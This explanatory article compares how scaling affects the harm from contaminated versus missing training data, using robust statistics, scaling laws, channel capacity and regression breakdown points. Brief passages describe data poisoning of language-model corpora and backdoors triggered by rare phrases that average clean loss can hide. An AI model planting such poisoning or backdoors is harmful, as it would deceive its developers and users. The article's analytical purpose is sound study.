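# Does Scaling Make Learners More Tolerant of Contaminated Data than of Missing Data?

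## What counts as contaminated data, missing data and scale

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to examples, called training data. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a language model learns from trillions of words of text. Some of the data may be false, like a mislabelled email or a forged web page, and some may be missing, like the emails nobody marked or text in a language that few people write online. Developers now train larger models on more data than they did a few years ago, which raises the question of whether this growth reduces the harm of false data faster than the harm of missing data.

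Two intuitions suggest that scaling makes learners more tolerant of contaminated data than of missing data. First, good data outweighs bad data, so a learner that sees a thousand correct statements of a fact and three wrong ones should settle on the correct version. Second, no amount of other data can replace what is missing, so a learner can't pick up Hungarian from a million pages of chemistry.

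More data does not always correct contamination, and it can make up for some missing data. True examples outvote false ones only when they are a large enough proportion of the data, and a bigger dataset from the same source usually contains more of both. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that the quantity of toxic and private text scraped from the web rises with the size of the dataset, "if not the frequency". If the errors all lean the same way, they can shift an average by the same amount at every size. A false example can also have no true example competing with it, for instance when it appears beside a phrase that occurs nowhere else in the data. Examples lost by chance, however, leave a smaller but fair sample, and more examples from the same source replace them completely.

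### Contaminated data and missing data

Contaminated data are training examples that do not come from the distribution the learner is meant to learn, whether by accident or on purpose. A distribution is the set of examples a source could produce, along with the probability of each. Missing data are examples, or parts of examples, that the learner should have seen but did not.

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the usual formal model of contamination in 1964. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes the learner as receiving examples from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution, Q is any other distribution, and ε is the probability that an example comes from Q.

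In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) define subtractive contamination, a counterpart to deletion, as selective removal that makes no outcome more than 1 + ε times as probable as it was. This is equivalent to letting a censor discard up to ε/(1 + ε) of the examples based on their content. With ε = 0.25, the censor may remove up to a fifth of the examples, and no outcome may become more than 25 percent more common among those that remain.

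In these models, ε is the fraction of the training data that is affected. If that fraction stays constant, the number of affected examples grows with the dataset. One percent of a million documents is ten thousand documents, and one percent of a billion is ten million. Experimenters who plant 250 poisoned documents in corpora of different sizes hold the number constant instead, so the fraction shrinks as the corpus grows. Larger datasets may therefore tolerate a larger number of bad examples without tolerating a larger fraction.

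### Chance or an adversary

The effect of losing or corrupting data also depends on how the affected examples are chosen. Suppose a record of coin tosses comes from either a fair coin or one that lands heads 55 percent of the time. If 5 percent of the tosses are deleted at random, the record only gets shorter, and more tosses make up for the loss. But if an adversary deletes 5 tails from every 100 tosses of the fair coin, or 5 heads from every 100 tosses of the biased one, either record has 50 heads to 45 tails, and we can't tell which coin produced it, however long it is. The adversary can also hide the difference by inserting 5 heads per 100 tosses of the fair coin, or 5 tails per 100 tosses of the biased one, which gives 55 heads to 50 tails in either case.

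Vallinayagam and colleagues proved a general version of this for the task of telling two known distributions apart. The learner needs the same number of samples, up to a constant factor, whether an adversary chooses what to delete or what to insert, provided the deleting adversary has a very slightly larger ε. This task is very different from language modelling, but the result shows that calling data "deleted" or "replaced" doesn't fully describe the damage without also saying who chose the changes.

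Adversaries also differ in what they know. An oblivious adversary chooses its corruption before the sample is drawn, while an adaptive adversary sees the sample first. The "strong" adversary in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) is adaptive and can both add and remove points, whereas a Huber adversary can only add them. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows that a learner can remove the adaptive adversary's advantage by collecting more data and training on a random subset of it. If n samples suffice against an oblivious adversary, on the order of n⁴ suffice against an adaptive one, or somewhat more when the adversary has many possible replacements for each example.

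A learner can need far more samples when deletions are adaptive than when they are oblivious. In Blanc and Valiant's example, a source draws uniformly from an unknown subset of m possible values, and the learner must estimate the subset's size. About √m samples are enough if the deletions are oblivious, but the learner needs about m if they are adaptive. For a million possible values, that is a thousand samples compared with a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

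Poisoning is contamination that an adversary plants to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the poisoner as someone who controls a subset of the training data and can insert or modify examples. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker cannot set the labels.

### Three kinds of missingness

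Statisticians classify missing data as missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR), names that confuse most people at first. The page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates all three with the example of a weighing scale.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a value is missing is unrelated to the data. For example, a weighing scale might miss some readings because its batteries run out. Losing these readings reduces information but introduces no bias.

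Data are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on what the learner can observe. For example, the scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and somebody has noted which surface each parcel stood on. The readings on each surface are then a fair sample of the parcels weighed there, so an analyst can average the two groups separately and combine the averages in proportion to the number of parcels in each group.

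Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap may depend on the missing value itself, as when a scale fails more often on heavy parcels. Suppose half the parcels weigh 2 kg and half weigh 10 kg, and the scale loses every second heavy reading. The true average is 6 kg, but the remaining readings average about 4.7 kg. Weighing more parcels with the same scale makes this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 6 kg.

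*Estimation Beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of missing data. Let X be the complete example and Ω the pattern of which parts are visible. Missing completely at random means that Ω is independent of X. Missing at random means that the probability of a pattern, given X, depends only on the parts of X that the pattern leaves visible. Missing not at random places no restriction on Ω, so it includes the other two as special cases. Writers often credit the whole scheme to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper, but according to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), Rubin defined only "missing at random" there and did not mention "missing completely at random".

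Gaps in real data are seldom the harmless kind. Ma and colleagues cite an income survey in which people with low or high earnings responded less often than those in the middle, with response rates from about 60 to 85 percent. This pattern was visible only because administrative records held the true earnings of people who had not responded.

Text corpora usually lose whole documents. If a document disappears and leaves no record of its language, date or origin, its absence cannot depend on anything observed. Under the formal definition, "missing at random" then means the same as "missing completely at random", so only two cases remain, deletion that is unrelated to content and deletion that depends on it.

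### Three meanings of scale

Scale can mean more data for the same model, a larger model on the same data, or growth in both. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its dataset's size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Adding data lowers the share of bad examples if their number stays fixed, but not if their number grows in proportion to the dataset. A larger model doesn't change the number or share of bad examples, but it can fit more patterns, some of which may come from the bad data.

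Hoffmann and colleagues measured how both kinds of growth affect ordinary pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a large corpus. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this law to the results:

L(N,D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the finite amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast each one falls as N or D grows.

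In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the data from a plot in the original paper and found that the curve's published constants did not fit them, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is then about 0.081 and the data penalty about 0.075. Unlimited text would remove only the data penalty, so that model's loss would never fall below about 1.90. Beyond a certain point, more data and a larger model are therefore poor substitutes for each other, and an experiment that varies only one of them does not test "scale" in general.

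Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Under the law, it is best to grow both in nearly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with one billion parameters would therefore get about 20 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by building Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

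The rule has held up under a fair amount of checking. The faulty constants had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gave about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways of counting the original models' parameters, differing by up to 15 percent, and the ratio stayed near 20 under all of them. *Skaling* (2026) disputes that the ratio is constant, because the best ratio fell as budgets grew in a different set of training runs. Developers often depart from the rule on purpose, since a small model takes less compute to run once trained. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-3 8B, at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

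When developers do follow the rule, the corpus grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The count of bad tokens therefore grows at the same rate if their share is constant, and their share shrinks in proportion if their count is constant. A million planted tokens make up 0.005 percent of the corpus for a one-billion-parameter model and about 0.00007 percent of Chinchilla's. The law has no term for the share or count of bad tokens, because D is the total number of tokens, whether true or false.

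### Two measures of tolerance

One measure of a defect's harm is how many extra samples would undo it. If half of a million examples are deleted at random, the effective sample size is 500,000, meaning that a learner gains as much from what remains as from 500,000 clean examples. Collecting two million examples instead would make up the loss. The other measure is the error floor, the error that remains however much data one adds. The parcel scale that drops heavy readings has an error floor of 1.3 kg if one simply averages the readings it shows.

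Ma and colleagues derive both quantities for estimating an average. Suppose that a clean value survives random deletion with probability q, and that a share ε of the n examples is contaminated. For a bell-shaped population with variance σ², the best guaranteed squared error is, up to constants, the sum of two terms. The first, σ²/(nq(1 − ε)), vanishes as n grows. The second, σ²κ², does not depend on n. Here κ = ε/(q(1 − ε)) is the ratio of contaminated examples to clean visible ones.

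Even when a defect sets no floor on the error, overcoming it can take so much data that the defect is close to incurable. Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, study an adversary who may hide some values in a bell-shaped population, choosing them by content, but may not alter any. Hiding can thin out any region of the data only by a limited factor, whereas a shift in the true average changes the frequency of very extreme values by an unlimited one. With enough data, the extreme values therefore reveal the average. But they are rare, so reaching an error of ρ in d dimensions takes roughly d·e^(1/ρ²) samples. Ignoring constants, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.25 takes about 160,000 times as many samples, compared with four times as many for clean data.

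The number of extra samples needed can also change abruptly with ε. In the two-distribution problem, Vallinayagam and colleagues found that a small enough ε leaves the number essentially unchanged, while at other values a tiny increase in ε can raise it enormously. A result at one level of contamination may therefore not hold at a slightly higher level.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Beyond it, there may be no guarantee left to measure. In Ma and colleagues' setting, it is q/(1 + q), where q is the probability that a clean value is observed. This equals one half when nothing is missing and one third when half the clean values are missing at random. At the breakdown point, contaminated examples are as numerous as the clean ones still visible, so missing data can reduce the share of contamination a learner can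 tolerate.

All of these quantities depend on which inputs are used to measure the error. The loss in the pretraining law is an average over ordinary text, and researchers usually report clean loss, the prediction error on uncontaminated text held out from training. An average can hide a backdoor, a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger phrase appears in one ordinary document in a million, a model that fails on it every time has at most one extra failure per million documents. According to NIST, a backdoor attacker needs control over inputs at test time as well as over training data, so the attacker can include the phrase in every request.

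## Estimating an average when one percent of the data is deleted or replaced

The simplest task for a learner is to estimate a single number. Suppose a learner must use n measurements to estimate the unknown centre of a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a variance of 1. With clean data, the best estimate is the mean of the measurements. Its typical error is 1/√n, so 10,000 points locate the centre to within about 0.01. If one percent of the points are deleted or replaced, the size of the error and whether more data can correct it depend on which of the two happens and on who picks the points.

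### The mean and the median

A single bad value can ruin the mean. If someone replaces one of 10,000 points with the number 1,000,000, the mean moves by about 100, and a larger number would move it further. The mean's breakdown point is therefore zero. (A Bayesian learner who assumes a bell curve without outliers shares this weakness.)

The median, the middle value in sorted order, barely moves. With 10,000 points, neighbours near the centre of the curve lie about 0.00025 apart, and replacing one point shifts the median by at most about that much. An adversary must control about half the points to move the median arbitrarily far, and this fraction is called its breakdown point. According to *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025), among estimators that shift by the same constant when a constant is added to every measurement, none has a higher breakdown point.

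The median has this protection but is less accurate than the mean on clean normal data. Its typical error there is about 1.25/√n, so it needs 57 percent more points to be equally accurate. The breakdown point is only the fraction of bad data at which the error becomes unlimited. One percent is far below the median's breakdown point of one half, but that much bad data can still move the median by an amount that more data cannot remove.

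### Losing values within a random one percent

If one percent of the points are deleted at random, the mean of the rest has a typical error of 1/√(0.99n), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. For 10,000 points the error is 0.01005 instead of 0.01, and collecting another 101 points makes up the difference.

Next, suppose that a censor reads the values and may hide some of them, but only within a random one percent of the points. A result of Ma and colleagues implies that this model also covers any process in which the chance of seeing a value depends on the value but always lies between 99 and 100 percent. In the income survey described earlier, where response rates ran from 60 to 85 percent, the same result lets us model the nonresponse as a censor who can hide answers from a random quarter of the people, plus a random loss of a fifth of the others.

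The censor shifts the mean most by hiding every value above the centre among the one percent it can delete. The upper half of the curve then has one percent fewer values than the lower half, which lowers the mean by about 0.004 and the median by about 0.006. Both shifts stay the same as n grows.

A learner who knows that the measurements follow a bell curve can do better, because very extreme values still indicate where the centre is. Ma and colleagues first consider a simple estimator, the midpoint between the largest and smallest visible values. It approaches the true centre as n grows, even if the censor hides a large share of the data. But extreme values vary a lot between samples, so even with a million clean points the midpoint's typical error is a little under 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the mean.

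The second estimator uses all the data. For each candidate centre, it considers every distribution of visible data that the censor could have produced from a bell curve centred there. It picks the centre for which one of these distributions is closest to the observed data, measured by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. This avoids most of the midpoint's random error.

Verchand and colleagues worked out how quickly the best possible error falls. For a share ε that is not close to 1, a bell curve in d dimensions and a fixed level of confidence, the error is, up to a constant factor,

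ε / √(log(1 + ε²n/d)).

When ε is a sizeable fixed share, this leads to the d·e^(1/ρ²) samples given earlier for an error of ρ. For a small ε, the number is closer to (d/ε²)(e^(ε²/ρ²) − 1). In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.01, this formula gives an error close to 1/√n while n is well below 10,000, so the censor hardly matters. Beyond that, the error falls much more slowly. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives an error of 0.0047 for a million points and 0.0023 for a trillion, so halving the error takes a million times as much data.

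Having no floor therefore helps little in practice here. The plain mean has a floor, but it is off by only about 0.004. We don't know the constant in the formula, so we can't say how many points a more sophisticated estimator would need to beat that.

### Letting an adversary choose

An adversary who may delete any one percent of the points can remove a whole region of the curve, which the censor can't do. Two overlapping bell curves show how much error this causes in the estimated average.

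Two normal curves with variance 1 and centres a distance g apart cross midway between the centres, and each lies above the other on its own side. The area between the curves on one side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It equals 2Φ(g/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. For small g this is close to 0.399g, because each curve is about 0.399 high at its peak.

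At g = 0.0251 the area is 0.01. Whichever curve the data come from, the adversary deletes the part of it that lies outside the other curve. Only the overlap remains, so the two cases look the same however much data there is. Any estimator must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least half the gap, or 0.0125.

The median does exactly this well. If the adversary deletes the top one percent, the new median is the old 49.5th percentile, which is 0.0125 below the centre. The mean moves by 0.027, about twice as far, but its shift is limited because the surviving values are all genuine, and deletion cannot add a false value such as 1,000,000.

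When the adversary replaces values instead, as in Huber's model, a random one percent of the points come from a distribution the adversary chooses, and the other 99 percent are clean. The adversary can't delete clean points, so it makes the two curves match by adding values. Given data from the left-hand curve, it inserts values where the right-hand curve is higher, and vice versa. Each clean curve has only 99 percent of its original weight, so the two cases look the same when 0.99 × 0.399g = 0.01. That makes g about 0.0253 and the floor about 0.0127.

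In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) state the general rule behind this calculation. Two distributions can become indistinguishable when their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.0101 for ε = 0.01. Loh shows that the median attains the resulting lower bound on the error. The worst contamination puts every bad value on one side, which moves the median to the point b where 0.99Φ(b) = 1/2, so b is again 0.0127.

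The nearly equal floors for deletion (0.0125) and replacement (0.0127) aren't a fair comparison, because the deleting adversary chose its points and the replacing adversary had to take a random one percent. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) defines a stronger replacing adversary that chooses which points to change. With 10,000 points and a budget of one percent, it can change any 100. The paper also defines an adversary that can remove any 100 points and another that can add 101. Changing a point amounts to removing one and adding another, so the stronger replacing adversary can remove values where one curve is higher and add them where the other is. This hides a gap of 0.0501 and doubles the floor to 0.0251. The median also attains this floor, since moving the lowest one percent of values far to the right shifts the median to the old 51st percentile.

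Vallinayagam and colleagues found the same factor of two for the problem of telling two known distributions apart. With a share ε of general contamination, the task needs at most a constant factor more samples than it does with slightly more than 2ε of the data deleted, and the 2 cannot be lowered in general.

The table below gives the typical error under the worst case of each kind of damage. This error combines the lasting shift with the random error from a finite sample.

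| What happens to one percent | Estimator | Error, 10,000 points | Error, 1,000,000 points | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance deletes it | Mean | 0.010 | 0.0010 | None |
| A censor hides values within a random one percent | Mean | 0.011 | 0.0041 | 0.0040 (none for the best estimator) |
| An adversary deletes any one percent | Median | 0.018 | 0.0126 | 0.0125 |
| An adversary replaces a random one percent | Median | 0.018 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 |
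| An adversary replaces any one percent | Median | 0.028 | 0.0251 | 0.0251 |

In this example, who picks the points matters more than whether they are deleted or replaced. Deleting chosen points instead of random ones creates an error floor, and replacing the chosen points instead of deleting them doubles that floor.

### Where more data stops helping

When an adversary replaces a randomly chosen one percent of the data, the median shifts by 0.0127, and more data does not reduce this shift. The median also has a random error of 1.25/√n, which falls to the size of the shift at about 9,800 points. The total error is 0.042 with 1,000 points, 0.018 with 10,000, 0.0133 with 100,000 and 0.0127 with a million. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 points removes more than half of the error, but going from 100,000 to a million removes about 4 percent.

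The learner can't measure the shift and subtract it, because it doesn't know which way the bad values pull the average. It also can't work out how many bad values there are, since the data do not reveal ε when the contaminating distribution is unknown, as Chen and colleagues point out.

The turning point comes later when there are more numbers to estimate. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that for a bell curve in p dimensions the best guaranteed squared error is, up to a constant, the larger of p/n and ε². The two are equal at n = p/ε², which with one percent contamination is 10,000 points in one dimension and 10 million in a thousand. A learner with many numbers to estimate may therefore keep improving with more data well after a simpler one has reached its error floor.

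John Tukey's generalisation of the median achieves this rate. Every line (or, in higher dimensions, every flat surface) through a candidate centre divides the points into two sides. The candidate's score is the smallest share of points on either side of any such line, and Tukey's median is the candidate with the highest score. Taking an ordinary median of each coordinate separately is much easier, but in the worst case its squared error has a floor of pε² instead of ε². In a thousand dimensions, this makes the floor on the error itself about 32 times as high. However, Tukey's median provides less protection against heavy contamination, since its breakdown point in several dimensions is at best one third. The number of parameters also affects breakdown in regression.

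By the same formula, bad points do not change the clean rate as long as their number is at most of the order of √(np). In one dimension, ignoring constants, the limit is 100 bad points in 10,000, 1,000 in a million and 10,000 in 100 million. The tolerable number rises, but the tolerable share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and then to 0.01 percent, so a dataset with a constant one percent of bad points exceeds the limit as it grows.

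If the number of bad points stays fixed, more data does make the harm from contamination small. A hundred bad points shift the median by up to 0.0127 when there are 10,000 points in all, and by about 0.000125 when there are a million, which is a tenth of the random error. The shift therefore falls a hundredfold. Scale helps more with missing data in this case. The error that a hundred randomly missing points add to the mean falls a thousandfold, from about 0.00005 at 10,000 points to about 0.00000005 at a million.

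Scale can also change which estimator is best. Huber proposed a compromise between the mean and the median. It chooses the centre that minimises the total penalty over all points, where each point's penalty grows with the square of its distance up to a cutoff k and in proportion to the distance after that. Loh derives an equation for the best cutoff, which gives k of about 1.95 for one percent contamination. If the contamination is symmetric, this estimator's variance is at most 6.5 percent above that of the mean on clean data, far better than the median's. But one-sided contamination shifts it by 0.021, compared with 0.0127 for the median. Huber's estimator has the smaller total error with fewer than about 2,000 points, because random error dominates, and the median has the smaller total error with more.

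### Missing and contaminated data together

Real datasets usually have both contaminated and missing values. Ma and colleagues analysed this case for several kinds of population, comparing arbitrary contamination with a censor who can only hide values. As before, q is the chance that a clean value is visible, σ² is the variance, and κ = ε/(q(1 − ε)) is the ratio of contaminated to visible clean examples. M₀ is the ordinary random error, σ²log(1/δ)/(nq(1 − ε)), where δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the guarantee. The entries are squared errors, up to constants, and the entry for hidden values from a bell curve also omits a possible logarithmic factor at intermediate levels of contamination.

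| Population | Arbitrary contamination | Hidden values only |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | M₀ + σ²κ² | M₀ + σ²log²(1 + κ)/log(nq(1 − ε)) |
| Tails no heavier than a bell curve's | M₀ + σ²κ²log(1/κ) | M₀ + σ² × the smaller of κ² and log(1 + κ) |
| Any population with finite variance | M₀ + σ²κ | M₀ + σ² × the smaller of κ² and κ |

M₀ shrinks to zero as n grows, and the error that remains is the floor. With one percent of the data affected, nothing else missing and σ = 1, κ is 0.0101. Ignoring constants, the floor for contaminated data is about 0.010 for a bell curve, 0.022 for other populations with light tails, and 0.10 if the learner knows only that the variance is finite. For hidden values, there is no floor for a bell curve, and the floor is about 0.010 in the other two cases.

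The second column shows how much the censor's result depended on the learner knowing the exact shape of the curve. Without that knowledge, the learner can no longer find the centre from extreme values, so censoring leaves an error floor too. But the floor from contamination rises much faster as the learner's assumptions weaken, and in the last row it is ten times as high as the floor from censoring.

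An example shows where the 0.10 comes from. One population contains only zeros, and another contains 99 percent zeros and one percent tens, so its average is 0.1. An adversary can make the first population look like the second by adding tens until they make up one percent of it. An adversary who may delete any one percent can make the second look like the first by removing all its tens. The censor cannot, because only one in a hundred of the tens falls within its reach, and hiding those lowers the average from 0.1 to about 0.099. When a rare group contributes much of the average, chosen deletions can therefore change it far more than nearly random ones.

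Under arbitrary contamination, no estimator can guarantee a finite error once ε reaches the breakdown point, q/(1 + q). If only one in ten clean values is visible, the breakdown point is about 9 percent. If only one in a hundred is visible, contaminating one percent of the data is enough to rule out such a guarantee. If values are only hidden, the breakdown point instead approaches 1 as the sample grows.

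Missing data does harm well before this point. Suppose one percent of the examples are contaminated and half of the clean values are deleted at random. The bad values then make up about 2 percent of what is visible, and the median's floor rises from 0.0127 to 0.0253. If nine tenths of the clean values are deleted, the floor rises to 0.127, ten times its original level, and more data from the same source does not lower it. Random deletion alone creates no floor, but here it raises the one due to contamination because the contaminated values all stay visible. If clean and contaminated values were deleted at random at the same rate, the share of bad values and the floor would not change.

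In several dimensions, a measurement may be only partly missing. Ma and colleagues handle this with an algorithm that first makes a rough estimate of each coordinate. It then sorts the examples into blocks and averages the visible entries in each block. If no example in a block has a visible entry for some coordinate, the algorithm fills in the current estimate. It then applies an estimator built to withstand contamination, and repeats the process on fresh data.

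The guarantees for such methods can be very loose. One fast estimator that meets the algorithm's requirements has a proven guarantee only for contamination up to 1 part in 300, which excludes the one percent case, and its error bound has a constant factor of 3 × 10¹⁴. The method may still work well, but rates of this kind describe how error changes with n and ε much better than they predict its size.

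### Limits on computing time

In one dimension, a computer can find the median by sorting a list. In many dimensions, the estimators that reach the theoretical limits have to check every direction in space, and the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension. A limit on computing time can therefore increase the error caused by both missing and contaminated data.

Verchand and colleagues found evidence that, when values are hidden, fast methods need far more samples than methods with unlimited computing time. When the censor controls a sizeable fixed share of the data, reaching an error of ρ takes roughly d·e^(1/ρ²) samples with unlimited computing time, but roughly d^(1/ρ²) for every fast method in several broad families. In 100 dimensions with ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants, that means about 5,500 samples versus 100 million. One of the families consists of statistical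 query algorithms, which use only approximate averages of functions over the data rather than individual examples. Many ordinary estimation methods work this way, so the result is good evidence that the problem is hard for fast methods, though it doesn't rule out a fast method of some other kind that needs fewer samples.

The hard part is measuring the tails of the distribution. A fast method can do this by averaging a high power of each value's distance from the candidate centre, which gives most of the weight to the extremes. Detecting a shift half as large requires a power four times as high. In d dimensions the method must control these averages in every direction, and the number of samples this requires grows like d raised to a multiple of the power.

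Less is known when the censor's share is small. The lower bound for fast methods is then roughly d^(ε²/ρ²), while the method that Verchand and colleagues analysed needs about d^(ε/ρ²). With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, the exponents are 4 and 400, again ignoring constants. But for linear regression with missing observations, they found a fast method that comes close to the theoretical limit.

With contamination, limited computing time can raise the error floor. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) studied an adversary who looks at the clean points and then adds bad ones. Their algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the dimension, and its error is within a factor of about √2 of the lowest possible. For one percent contamination, this raises the floor from 0.0125 to about 0.018 in any number of dimensions.

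If the adversary can also remove clean points, fast methods appear to do worse. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a statistical query algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries to get its error below the order of ε√(log(1/ε)). When ε is one percent, the extra factor √(log(1/ε)) is about 2.1.

### Filling the gaps with junk

For the best possible learner, missing values are never harder to deal with than replaced ones, provided the learner can see where the gaps are. It can fill each gap with any number. This produces a complete dataset in which up to one percent of the values are false, and an adversary who replaces values could have produced the same dataset. Any method that guarantees a certain error against every such adversary therefore guarantees the same error here. The best learner can always use this approach, and there may be a better one for missing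 values.

The argument holds for any estimated quantity and any dataset size. It also holds if we compare only fast methods, because filling gaps takes almost no computing time. It fits Blanc and Valiant's description of deletion, in which an adversary turns a data point into a blank symbol. For the censor, filling the gaps is unnecessary because, as Verchand and colleagues note, the values that remain visible already fit Huber's model with the same ε.

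However, the learner must know how many values are missing. If the order of the data doesn't matter, that is enough, because the learner can add that many junk values at the end. If the order does matter, as it does for the words of a sentence, the learner must also know where the gaps are. A collection of documents with no record of what was removed may not contain either the number of gaps or their locations.

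The comparison also requires both adversaries to pick their points under the same rules. Junk-filling proves that deleting any one percent is no worse than replacing any one percent, which agrees with the floors of 0.0125 and 0.0251. The proof doesn't apply when the replaced one percent is random. In the bell-curve example, deleting any one percent is still no worse, but only just, and showing this took a separate calculation.

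Finally, the argument compares worst cases, so the guarantee has to cover the most harmful replacements. Accidental errors are often much milder, and a particular false value can even be more useful than a gap. For example, a measurement rounded to one decimal place is strictly false but still contains most of the information.

This argument doesn't apply to a learner that isn't the best, because such a learner may never fill gaps with random numbers. For example, a learner might discard every row with a gap and then take the median of each column. In a table with 10,000 rows and 1,000 columns, if one percent of the entries are deleted at random, each row survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the learner will probably have no rows left. If an adversary instead replaces a random one percent of the entries in each column, the learner keeps all 10,000 rows, and the typical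 error in each column is at most about 0.018. This learner is far more tolerant of contaminated data than of missing data, and filling the gaps with random numbers would greatly improve it. Discarding incomplete rows is common in data analysis.

The argument also does not show which kind of harm shrinks faster as the dataset grows. The harm from contamination could start out much larger than the harm from missing data and shrink faster, yet remain larger at every dataset size.

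### Erasures and errors in a message

Communication engineers make the same comparison precisely. Suppose someone sends a long string of zeros and ones over a noisy line. On an erasure channel, each bit is lost with probability ε, and the receiver sees a mark in its place. On a symmetric channel, each bit flips to the other value with probability ε, and nothing marks the error. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, in bits of message per bit sent, at which the receiver can recover the message with as small a chance of error as desired.

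The erasure channel has a capacity of 1 − ε. The symmetric channel has a capacity of 1 − H(ε), where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

When one percent of bits are affected, the capacity is 0.99 for the erasure channel and about 0.919 for the symmetric channel, which flips bits instead of erasing them. A million-bit message therefore needs about 1,010,000 transmitted bits over the erasure channel and about 1,088,000 over the symmetric channel. At ten percent, the capacities are 0.90 and 0.53. At fifty percent, the erasure channel still delivers half a bit of message for every bit sent, while the symmetric channel delivers nothing, because its output is random whatever the input.

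Flips reduce capacity more than erasures do because the receiver has to work out where the flips are. H(ε) is the average number of bits per position needed to describe which positions have flipped, and the sender has to use that much of the transmission to make them recoverable. On the erasure channel, the receiver can see the positions from the marks.

Junk-filling also works here, because the receiver can toss a coin for each erased bit. Half the guesses will be right, so one percent of erasures becomes half a percent of flips. A symmetric channel with half a percent of flips has a capacity of about 0.955. This is higher than the 0.919 for one percent of flips, as the argument requires, but lower than the 0.99 available to a receiver who leaves the gaps alone and uses the erasure marks.

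Unlike the contaminated average, neither channel has an error floor at rates below its capacity. Longer messages with well-chosen redundancy can make the chance of a decoding error arbitrarily small, even though the share of damaged bits stays the same. This works because the bits are damaged at random and the sender designs the redundancy in advance to suit the noise. A set of measurements has no sender to add redundancy, and an adversary can push all the errors in the same direction.

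The advantage of erasures also depends on the gaps being marked. If a line drops bits without marking the gaps, each dropped bit moves every later bit forward by one place, and the receiver can no longer tell which position any bit came from.

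## Regression and classification as the model gains parameters

An average has one unknown number for each thing measured. A regression model has a coefficient for every input variable, and a classifier may have millions of parameters, so both the model and the dataset can grow. In theory, a larger model makes some regressions easier to ruin, whether examples are replaced or deleted. For classifiers, model size hardly matters if the errors are random, but it can matter a lot if an adversary knows which input the classifier will receive.

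### How many bad examples a regression can survive

Linear regression predicts a response, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each of p inputs, such as floor area and age, by a coefficient and adding the results. One input is usually a constant 1, whose coefficient is the intercept. Least squares, the usual method, chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors. Like the mean, it has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single extreme example can move the fit arbitrarily far.

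Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, ignores the examples that fit worst. It minimises the sum of only the h smallest squared errors, where h is at least about half of n. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, gives its breakdown point for the best choice of h:

(⌊(n − p)/2⌋ + 1)/n

The brackets mean rounding down. This breakdown point is also the highest that any regression-equivariant estimator can have. An estimator is regression-equivariant if adding a linear function of the inputs to every response changes the estimated coefficients by exactly that function's coefficients. For example, if every house became £100 per square metre more expensive, the estimated price per square metre should rise by £100.

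With 1,000 examples, the highest possible breakdown point falls from 0.476 with 50 coefficients to 0.051 with 900, at which point 51 bad examples are enough to ruin the fit.

An argument in *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) explains why. Two very different straight lines can cross at one of the data points. That point fits both lines, so only the other points can show which line is right. With p coefficients, two very different fits can agree on p − 1 examples. When p is 900, only 101 of the 1,000 examples can distinguish the two fits. Suppose an adversary changes the responses of 51 of these to match the wrong fit. We would see the same data if the wrong fit were right and the adversary had changed the other 50. An equivariant estimator that withstood both attacks would have to stay close to both fits, but the fits can be arbitrarily far apart.

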